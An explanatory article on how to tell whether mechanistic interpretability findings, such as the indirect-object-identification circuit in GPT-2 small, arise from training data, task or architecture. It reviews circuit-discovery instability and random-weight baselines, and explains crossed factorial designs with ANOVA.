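# Using crossed experiments to tell whether an interpretability finding comes from data, task or architecture

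## What does it mean to attribute an interpretability finding to data, task or architecture?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but do not write the resulting computations, and in almost all cases do not understand them. A finding might be that one component of a network copies names, or that one layer holds the information needed to tell singular from plural. It could result from the examples the network learned from (the data), the objective it was trained to optimise (the task), the way its designers wired it (the architecture), or chance, since training starts from random numbers. A researcher who studies a single network sees only one setting of each, and so cannot tell which of them produced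 the finding. A crossed experiment compares networks in every combination of, for example, two architectures and two datasets. Researchers can then estimate how much architecture and data each affect the finding, and whether the effect of one depends on the other.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

One well-studied finding concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. GPT-2 small is a transformer, a network that keeps a vector of numbers for each token and updates those vectors layer by layer. The numbers the network computes while processing a text are called its activations. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each token so far and adds to the current position's vector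 a mixture of information from the heavily weighted positions; researchers say that the head "attends" to them. The other main part of a layer, the feed-forward block, processes each position separately.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how GPT-2 small continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they named the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and things. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the model rated the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time.

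A simple rule solves the task: collect the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found three main kinds of attention head that together carry out this rule.

- Duplicate token heads operate at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) operate at the end of the prompt. They pick up that signal and lower the attention that later heads pay to "John".
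- Name mover heads, also at the end, attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

The whole circuit, the subset of components that carries out the behaviour, contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. These 26 fall into seven classes, including induction heads, which recur throughout this literature. Given a text of the form "A B … A", an induction head at the second A attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. Unusually, the output of the induction heads in the IOI circuit helps to signal the repeated name. Negative name mover heads make the correct answer less likely. Backup name mover heads do little unless researchers disable the regular name movers, in which case they take over the copying.

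The evidence for the circuit comes from ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about who appeared twice and leaves the rest. When they ablated every head outside the circuit this way, the model kept 87% of its original margin in favour of the correct name. The account is still incomplete, because a search for the most damaging sets of heads to remove found large gaps between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's.

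Researchers also use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property, such as which name is the subject, from a network's activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which claims each method supports. A successful probe establishes an association, meaning that the property can be read from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. An ablation shows that a component affects behaviour on the prompts tested. Neither method explains why training produced the component. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) criticises the field for mostly asking why a model did X on a given input, and argues that it is more scientific to ask why the model developed the behaviour.

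### Why is the circuit there?

For the IOI circuit, at least six answers are compatible with what Wang and colleagues measured.

- The training data could be responsible. English prose is full of sentences in which two people appear and one then does something to the other, and a mechanism that sorts out the names improves prediction on such text.
- The training task was to predict the next token of every kind of text. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, suggests that the pressure of many tasks at once makes circuits in broadly trained models more complicated than IOI requires.
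- A circuit made of attention heads needs an architecture that has them, and a chain of several steps needs enough layers.
- Some detail of the training procedure may matter. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training, which rewards redundancy.
- The seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, might have tipped this run towards this solution and another run towards a different one.
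- The finding could depend on the 15 templates. With other prompts, the same analysis of the same weights might have returned another circuit.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and different parts of the circuit may have different causes. For example, the task might explain why name movers exist, while the negative name movers might be an accident.

The list also indicates what one has to specify to identify the network a finding is about. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training dataset. Dropout fits under none of these, so it is safer to add the training procedure as a fourth item. The seed usually sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. A model's recipe is everything else that determines how it is trained, and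 two runs of one recipe with different seeds produce two model instances.

### Two kinds of data and two kinds of task

"Data" and "task" can each refer to training or to evaluation, and people easily confuse the two. GPT-2 small's training data were English web pages, and its training task was next-token prediction. When Wang and colleagues examined the model, the evaluation data were inputs made from their templates, and the evaluation task was indirect object identification (IOI), which nobody had trained the model to do.

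*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a 2021 study of an earlier language model, shows how an effect of the evaluation data can be mistaken for something the model learned. It describes a common procedure: run many sentences through the model, pick a neuron, and look for what its most strongly activating sentences have in common. For neuron 221 in the final layer, different collections of sentences suggested different concepts, even though the model's weights were the same. A researcher with only one of those collections would have reported that BERT had learned a neuron for a single simple concept, and attributed to training a pattern that came partly from the choice of test sentences.

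Circuits have the same problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests in three models on variants of four tasks, including seven variants of IOI. A circuit found on one variant reproduced the model's behaviour on another in fewer than half of the pairs. If two teams studied two models with slightly different IOI prompts and found different circuits, they could easily attribute the difference to the models even if the prompts caused it. An earlier study of GPT-2 small, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), reports a smaller change. On prompts that repeat the other name as well, the model reused every component of the original circuit and added connections. These results do not strictly conflict, because a circuit of limited size can fail on new prompts even though the model still uses all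 its components.

A difference in mechanism can also be wrongly credited to the training task. Adhikari trained tiny transformers from scratch only on a symbolic version of IOI, with six names and 60 possible sequences. A model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly. One head contributes roughly the sum of the two names' vectors and the other roughly their difference, so the wrong name cancels out. With only one head, the model split its probability about evenly between the two names. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on essentially the same task, but that model was trained on next-token prediction and uses a different mechanism. Adhikari's experiment shows that this simplified IOI doesn't by itself require a 26-head circuit. It doesn't show that next-token prediction caused the complexity of GPT-2 small's circuit, because Adhikari's models also had different training data,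 no feed-forward blocks and a vocabulary of eight tokens.

Even careful authors use these words in ways that can mislead. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two code-writing models on Python and Rust and called whatever stayed constant between the models "task-determined". But both are language models of code, and the study did not vary their training task, so their agreement cannot show that the task is the cause. Wilam explicitly states a similar limit on "model-determined", which covers training corpus, architecture and initialisation without separating them.

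### The counterfactual question

Attributing a finding to a factor means answering a counterfactual question: what would the finding have been if only that factor had been different? We write F(A, D, T, s) for the finding in a network with architecture A, training data D, training task T and seed s, with the rest of the procedure fixed. The data explain the finding if F(A, D, T, s) differs from F(A, D′, T, s), where D′ is different training data.

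One has to state the alternative D′, because "English rather than Chinese" and "this corpus without its repetitive documents" are different contrasts and can have different answers. One also has to state what one holds fixed. Biderman and colleagues point out that how an example affected one particular run is a different question from what would happen if one reshuffled the data and retrained. Sometimes one cannot keep everything else the same. A seed that fixes the starting weights of a transformer has no counterpart in a network with differently shaped weights, so a comparison of architectures has to average over several seeds on each side.

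Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) come closest to the ideal in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They used Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, which are open and whose training anyone can repeat. They estimated which training samples contributed most to the formation of induction heads, then retrained the models with the original seeds and data order while deleting or duplicating those samples, at most 10% of the total. Deleting them delayed the heads and duplicating them made the heads form sooner, while doing the same to random samples had little effect. Highly repetitive text such as LaTeX and XML mattered most. The heads eventually reached similar strength in all the runs, so the samples affected when induction heads formed but apparently not whether they formed, and the attribution depends on which of these findings is being explained.

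Most evidence falls well short of this. The guess about dropout and backup heads is an example. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a model trained without dropout and found that when one attention layer was ablated, a later one partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation, imperfect and noisy, in several model families. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair in general. But *The Hydra Effect* used a model with 7 billion parameters and a different task, factual recall. We still don't know whether GPT-2 small would have its backup name movers without dropout. The direct way to find out is to train it several times with dropout and several times without.

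Comparisons of the IOI circuit across released models have the same weakness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture, and found largely the same circuit in both. That is decent evidence that the main mechanism does not depend on English. They found negative name movers only in GPT-2 small, but it is less clear that language explains this difference, because the two models also differ in seed and training procedure. These heads vary even among English models. According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), the corresponding head in GPT-2 medium suppresses the repeated name, which helps, whereas those in GPT-2 small suppress the correct one. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*,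 examined a network with no attention heads and traced much of the computation to layer 39. Mamba differs from GPT-2 small in architecture, size and training data, so comparing these two models can't show which of the three accounts for a difference.

### How far a claim reaches

Asking whether a finding comes from data, task or architecture also means asking how far it generalizes, because it extends to other networks to the extent that the factors that differ between them don't change it. Claims come at four levels.

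| Claim about | For the IOI circuit | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One model instance | The released GPT-2 small uses this circuit on these prompts | An ablation in those weights with the wrong result |
| A recipe | GPT-2 small's recipe yields such a circuit whatever the seed | A rerun that solves IOI another way |
| A class of architectures | Transformer language models that solve IOI do so with such a circuit | A transformer, of any size or training, with another mechanism |
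| Trained networks in general | Any network that learns IOI learns a version of this mechanism | A network of any kind with another mechanism |

Wang and colleagues have evidence only for the top row. They hoped their findings would apply more widely, and compared their work to the study of model organisms in biology, but in their own first look at GPT-2 medium, not all the influential heads attended to the two names. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers typically do not know whether circuits found in GPT-2 small exist in GPT-2 medium or in a model trained from another seed. They see the same overreach in papers that draw conclusions about "language models" from models trained mostly on English.

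There is a stronger case for placing some findings in the lower rows. Trott argues that induction heads are good candidates because tracking repeated token sequences directly helps predict the next token. *Towards Universality* (2024) describes induction circuits in both a transformer and Mamba.

The most ambitious claim is the universality hypothesis, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a property of the input, such as a curved edge, to which a neuron or combination of neurons responds. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several vision architectures, and some low-level features also in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet pictures. They called the hypothesis speculative and the evidence anecdotal. If the hypothesis held in its strongest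 form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it was mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models, one at a time. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate possibilities.

Universality, applied to attribution, is the claim that changing the architecture, data or task makes little difference to a finding. Later versions of the claim are much weaker. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, which leaves open what happens when the data are not similar. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes a strong form, in which the same core circuits arise in all models with similar tasks, data and techniques, from a weak form, and finds support only for the weak form. Part of that support comes from *A Toy Model of Universality*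 (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), which trained small networks of differing architectures to combine the elements of mathematical groups. Every network learned circuits from one family, which the mathematics of the problem fully describes, but each network learned an arbitrary selection from that family in an arbitrary order. Whether this result counts for or against universality depends on how similar two mechanisms must be to count as the same.

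## What can go wrong when a finding rests on one model and one analysis?

Most published circuits and features each come from a single trained model, analyzed with one set of test inputs and one method. Before attributing such a finding to training data, task or architecture, researchers need to know whether a different analysis of the same weights would also produce it.

### Evaluation data

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* gave an early warning in 2021, when it showed that neuron 221 appeared to encode different concepts in different text collections. The Quora questions that activated the neuron most were about the meaning of songs, while the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most began with dates.

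To see how common this was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was a random draw or the top ten for some neuron. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random draws, but they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Across four text collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

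The researchers traced this largely to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar activation vectors, and each text collection occupies its own region of activation space. Within one collection, the sentences furthest in any direction are therefore often neighbours, and they share a topic or form even when the direction has no meaning. Some directions did carry more information. For roughly a quarter of the word–neuron pairs in a given collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. But only 7% of pairs had such a trend in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections, so the researchers recommend testing on several datasets.

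Some researchers are now more optimistic about single neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) discusses an essay in which the company Goodfire argues that many individual neurons in feed-forward blocks are already interpretable. This doesn't directly contradict the BERT result, because the BERT "neurons" were coordinates of the final layer's output vector, not units inside a feed-forward block.

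### Circuit discovery and its settings

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit largely by hand. Researchers now often use automated methods, and edge attribution patching (EAP) is among the most common.

1. Treat the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and feed-forward blocks, plus the input and output. An edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.
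2. Pair each prompt x with a corrupted prompt x′ that calls for a different answer, for example by making a singular subject plural.
3. Choose a number L that measures the behaviour, usually the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong answer.
4. Define the effect of an edge as the change in L when the model processes x but this one edge carries the value it would have had on x′. Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every edge and every prompt.
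5. Estimate all the effects at once instead. Record the values a and a′ that each edge carries on x and x′, and compute the gradient ∂L/∂a, which is how fast L changes as the value changes. The edge's score is (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a. This would be exact if L changed in a straight line between the two values.
6. Average the scores over all prompts and keep the edges with the largest ones. These form the circuit.

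A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted runs, which helps when L does not change linearly.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable the resulting circuits are. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and "greater-than", where the model has to complete a span of years with a later year. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a Meta model with about a billion parameters) and a version of the latter that Meta tuned to follow instructions. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. This ratio, the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common.

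Part of the instability is present even when effects are computed exactly. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An edge can matter a lot for one prompt and little for the next, and the approximation adds noise to this variation.

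They then changed the dataset in three ways and reran the discovery each time. They resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, so some prompts appeared several times in a dataset and others not at all. They also generated new prompts of the same kind and, for every task except subject–verb agreement, paraphrased the original prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits.

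| Task | Model | Resampled | Fresh prompts | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
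| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

Over the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so rewording the prompts changed the circuits least. Oddly, reusing old prompts changed them more than writing new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes, while individual edges vary with the sample. A resampled dataset also has fewer distinct prompts, which probably explains some of the gap. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an average of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only GPT-2 small's agreement circuit reaches it, and that circuit has only one edge.

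Changing the settings had larger effects. With the data fixed, they ran seven versions of the pipeline on the instruction-tuned Llama and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.53 on agreement, 0.09 on greater-than and 0.07 on IOI. In another test, they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, and the circuit depended on the amount of noise.

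These numbers need careful interpretation, because many of the circuits are tiny and don't work. The seven Llama circuits for IOI had between 3 and 12 edges, and they disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Two six-edge circuits that differ in one edge have a Jaccard index of only 0.71. So for Llama, the low overlap may reflect EAP's failure to find a good circuit more than the existence of many good ones. There is also some consistency between circuits. In 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small, found with varying settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared, and seven of them appeared in over 80% of the circuits.

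### Which analysis choices matter most?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied GPT-2 small on IOI and crossed seven analysis choices instead of changing a few at a time. The choices included the ablation method, the evaluation metric, the wording of the prompts and the sample of prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers dominate and how many components take part.

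Two combinations of analysis choices gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour is in early layers and involves many components (41%), and the next most common was that it is in late layers and involves few (28%). Fixing the metric reduced the disagreement to 59%, while fixing any other single choice left it at 70% or more. Fixing the prompt wording or sample made almost no difference, although the study included only two wordings.

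Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random sets of edges, so the circuits do carry information. The exact percentages also depend on which combinations were kept. The rule for choosing circuit size rejected most combinations for three of the four metrics, and about half the remaining circuits came from the fourth.

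Picking the circuit with the best faithfulness score does not reliably settle such disagreements, because the worse circuit sometimes scores higher. The score measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's when other values replace everything outside the circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the score picks the better of two circuits of equal size. They counted a circuit as better if it agreed more often with the intact model's answers on new prompts or, for the greater-than task, if it gave a valid year more often. They ran four discovery methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. When the replacement values came from other prompts, the worse circuit had the higher score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. When the replacement values were zeros, this happened in 38% to 44% of pairs.

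The ranking seems to go wrong because the remaining components receive inputs they would not get in normal operation. In 96 of 100 selected cases, putting back some of the original signals corrected it. The size of the error depends on what replaces the original signals. With values from other prompts, the wrongly preferred circuit was on average only one or two percentage points worse, which is close to a tie. With zeros, the average loss for one method was 12 points. The measure used to judge the circuits is also not neutral, because Geng and colleagues also replaced signals with values from other prompts when they measured behaviour on new prompts.

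### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

This would matter less if the different circuits were interchangeable. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that they often are. They used a copying task in which the prompt contains a random sequence of words and later repeats the first five, and the model has to produce the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training corpus, added a mixed control condition, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

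The circuits for rare words were larger and had different edges, but edges found with one frequency band also worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most bands shared gave at least 99% of the circuit's performance. To check that the method could detect a real difference, it was also tested on small transformers trained to follow two different rules, where it found separate mechanisms. It could still have missed advantages of less than about one to three percentage points.

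Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about IOI. Pairs of circuits got similar numbers of prompts right, but the prompts they got right overlapped hardly more than chance would predict. The two results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Makou and colleagues used one discovery method with a carefully chosen threshold and changed only the words in the prompts. Mahale changed the method and kept circuits of very different quality. Changing the inputs may yield interchangeable circuits even if changing the method does not.

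The copying experiment is also the closest evidence on the effect of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, although Makou and colleagues did not vary the tokenizer. They used only single-token words and matched their lengths, so word splitting cannot explain their results. A name that is one token for one model may be two for another, which then has to copy both tokens in the right order. A researcher could easily mistake the extra machinery for an effect of architecture. Careful choice of prompts reduces this risk, but isolating the tokenizer's effect requires training models that differ only in their tokenizers.

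### Several explanations can fit the same network

Even with better data and better estimates, more than one circuit might remain as a possible explanation. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle determine a unique value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations.

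The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The search for explanations went in two directions.

- Starting from circuits, they tested parts of the network on their own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each could be read as a combination of logic gates in 536 different ways on average.
- Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. The test was to copy these neurons' values from a run on another input and see whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 perfect placements in total.

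As they widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, apparently because the gates had to share neurons. The reduction was statistically significant up to four gates, with no clear change after that.

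Longer training did little to reduce the number of explanations. Pushing the training loss down to 0.00001 or below slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fit, but not the number of placements per algorithm. When the analysis started from circuits, the count was lower only at the highest loss and otherwise stayed about the same. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations. The training data also mattered in some cases. Unbalanced inputs led to more valid circuits, while noisy inputs led to fewer circuits but more interpretations of each.

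Many explanations may fit XOR because it has only four cases to get right, whereas a language task has thousands that could rule some out. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ but think this has to be demonstrated. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* provides some evidence from three families of pretrained language models. When a model's confidence in its answer was low, several groups of neurons were often each sufficient to produce that answer. Such alternatives were less common when confidence was high.

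Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. This came up in a dispute about methods that edit one direction in a model's activations. Critics argued that such an edit can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, making the explanation an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under the critics' definition, and that the cases found in practice came from the critics' way of training and evaluating. Méloux and colleagues read the exchange as suggesting that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a model.

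That seems right for someone who wants to control one model, but it is less helpful for attributing a finding to data, task or architecture. If thousands of explanations fit each of two networks and a researcher reports one for each, the two reports can differ even if the networks work in the same way.

### The missing untrained baseline

Some findings do not depend on a model's training. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, are small networks that learn to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Researchers hope that each unit corresponds to one concept. To score a unit automatically, they have a language model write a description from texts that activate the unit, then measure how well the description predicts which tokens activate it.

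Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The automated interpretability scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings and overlapped for the largest model. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token got a new random vector. This suggests that the scores were similar because a random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can learn units that respond to a single word, which are easy to describe.

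Training still makes a difference. In trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. An earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that the scores differed between trained and random models, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest model. Other researchers found far more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess games than in random ones. But the random baseline shows that a high score alone isn't evidence of learned features. If a finding also appears with random weights, neither the training data nor the training task can be necessary for it, and the likely causes are the architecture and the evaluation data.

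*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such false positives to a famous neuroscience demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found activity in a dead salmon. Neuroscientists could fix that error by correcting for the number of tests. According to the paper, interpretability's problem is harder because neural networks contain many structures that could each account for a behaviour on their own.

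### What can a study of one model establish?

Studying one model is still useful because a single case can prove that something is possible. The IOI work showed that a language model can solve a task through a chain of attention heads that people can understand. A single case can also refute a general claim, as when *The Hydra Effect* found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

Another reason to study only one model is to analyze it in depth. Méloux and colleagues (2026) computed exact edge effects only in GPT-2 small because of the computation required, and the exhaustive search for XOR circuits was feasible only in tiny networks. Spreading the same effort over ten models would have meant a cruder analysis of each.

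New methods also need a shared test case. Mahale chose GPT-2 small and IOI, arguing that the results would be comparable with those of earlier studies, which used models of this scale. A test case with a known answer is even better, and Geng and colleagues included ten small models built to contain a specified computation.

These arguments justify using one model to make claims about that model, or to show that something can happen or need not happen, but not to make claims about language models in general or about why a mechanism arose. They also don't justify relying on one analysis, because showing that something can happen still requires good evidence that it happened in the model studied. Researchers can do most of the checks in this section without training another model. They can use several datasets, resample the prompts, try other metrics, and compare the model with a copy that has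 random weights.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, distinguish checking whether a result can be reproduced from checking whether it transfers to new models and data. They audited 30 pieces of interpretability research, including 20 produced by AI agents, and over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check. Many findings therefore need work before it makes sense to ask whether they generalize.

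## How does a crossed design separate the causes?

The checks in the previous section work on a model that already exists. To find out whether training data, task or architecture produced a finding, researchers have to train several models and choose which combinations of the three to use. In the early twentieth century, R. A. Fisher and Frank Yates developed methods for choosing such combinations, mostly for agricultural trials at Rothamsted in England. Researchers can use the same methods on neural networks.

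### The parts of a crossed experiment

Take an invented experiment. A researcher trains some transformers and some LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it. Half the networks of each kind learn from ordinary English, and the other half from the same text with its word order scrambled. A probe then tries to read from each network's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than chance, and 100 means it is always right. The average scores are:

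| | Intact text | Scrambled text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 | 25 | 55 |
| LSTM | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 45 | 15 | 30 |

The design has two factors, architecture and training data, each with two levels. It crosses them by training every architecture on every kind of text, which gives four combinations, or cells.

Some factors cannot be crossed. LSTMs have no attention heads, so the number of heads can vary only among the transformers, and statisticians say that it is nested within architecture. Nesting is easy to miss when the levels have the same names in each group. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two AI coding agents in 144 combinations of six factors. One factor was reasoning effort, which was set to low, default or max. These labels stood for different settings in the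 two agents, so He and colleagues estimated the effect of effort separately for each agent.

Replicates are additional training runs in the same cell, usually with new seeds. They show how much the finding varies by chance alone, which is the baseline for judging differences between cells.

Blocking means grouping runs that share an unwanted source of variation and comparing them within the group. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, blocked runs by seed when comparing design changes in small language models. Configurations with the same seed received identical batches of text, so an unusually easy stretch of text could not favour one of them.

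Randomisation protects against differences that nobody thought to control. Clinical trials assign treatments to patients at random, and researchers can similarly randomise the order in which they train networks. If they train all the transformers before a software update and all the LSTMs after it, the update and the architecture are confounded. A random order makes this unlikely.

### Why not change one thing at a time?

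A researcher who changes one factor at a time from a baseline, instead of crossing them, can't tell whether the factors' effects add up. In the invented experiment, this researcher would train the transformer on intact text (85), the transformer on scrambled text (25) and the LSTM on intact text (5). Scrambling the text lowers the score by 60 points, and switching to the LSTM lowers it by 80. If the two losses added up, an LSTM trained on scrambled text would score −55. It actually scores 5, but the researcher would never have trained it.

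Testing factors one at a time can mislead, as a trial of text messages for smokers shows. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) use a simplified version of the trial in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*. Some messages aimed to increase smokers' capability to quit, and others their opportunity. With neither kind, 41% of the smokers had quit after a month. The figure was 43% with either kind alone, but only 31% with both. Someone who had tested each kind separately would probably have recommended sending both.

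*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that adding or removing components one at a time won't reveal that two of them help only in combination.

A full factorial design requires training models for every combination of factor levels. With k factors at two levels each, there are 2ᵏ combinations, compared with k + 1 when changing one factor at a time. Five factors give 32 combinations instead of 6.

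The factorial has more cells than the one-at-a-time design, but it uses its runs more efficiently. With one run in each of the 32 cells, every factor is at one level in 16 runs and at the other in the remaining 16, so all 32 runs contribute to the estimate of every main effect. To compare 16 runs with 16 runs for each factor, the one-at-a-time design would need 16 runs in each of its 6 cells, or 96 in total. Fisher made this argument for efficiency. He also argued that a conclusion has a wider basis if other conditions varied in the experiment, and Walwyn and colleagues report that he considered this the most important argument. For example, an effect of scrambling that appears in four architectures is better evidence for a general claim than one measured very precisely in a single architecture.

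### The two-factor model

The standard model writes each score as a sum of five terms:

y_ijk = μ + α_i + β_j + (αβ)_ij + ε_ijk

Here y_ijk is the score of the k-th run with architecture i and data j.

- μ is the grand mean, the average over all cells. In the example it is 30.
- α_i is the main effect of architecture i, the difference between its average and the grand mean. It is +25 for the transformer and −25 for the LSTM.
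- β_j is the main effect of data j, which is +15 for intact text and −15 for scrambled text.
- (αβ)_ij is the interaction, the part of a cell's average that the first three terms leave over. For the transformer on intact text, they add up to 30 + 25 + 15 = 70. The actual average is 85, so the interaction is +15.
- ε_ijk is the error, the difference between one run and the average of its cell.

When each factor has two levels, people often report the main effect as the difference between the two averages, which is 50 points for architecture and 30 for data. Yates defined the interaction as half the difference between the effect of one factor at the two levels of the other. Scrambling lowers the transformer's result by 60 points and doesn't change the LSTM's, so the interaction is also 30 points. Halving the difference gives all three effects the same precision, but readers can easily overlook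 that a reported interaction of 30 means the architectures' responses differ by 60 points.

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) measures how much of the total variation comes with each term. Let there be a architectures, b datasets and n runs per cell, and let ȳ be the grand mean, ȳ_i and ȳ_j the averages for one architecture and one dataset, and ȳ_ij the average of a cell. The sums of squares are:

- Architecture: SS_A = bn · Σ(ȳ_i − ȳ)²
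- Data: SS_D = an · Σ(ȳ_j − ȳ)²
- Interaction: SS_AD = n · Σ(ȳ_ij − ȳ_i − ȳ_j + ȳ)²
- Error: SS_E = Σ(y_ijk − ȳ_ij)²

If every cell has the same number of runs, these four sums of squares add up to the total, SS_T. With one unit per cell, the example gives 2 × (25² + 25²) = 2,500 for architecture, 900 for data and 900 for the interaction. Architecture therefore accounts for 58% of the variation between cells, data for 21% and the interaction for 21%.

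To test whether an effect is larger than chance would produce, we divide its mean square by the mean square of the error, MS_E. This ratio is the F statistic, and it should be around 1 if the effect is zero. A mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of values in it that can vary independently. The degrees of freedom are a − 1 for architecture, b − 1 for data, (a − 1)(b − 1) for the interaction and ab(n − 1) for error.

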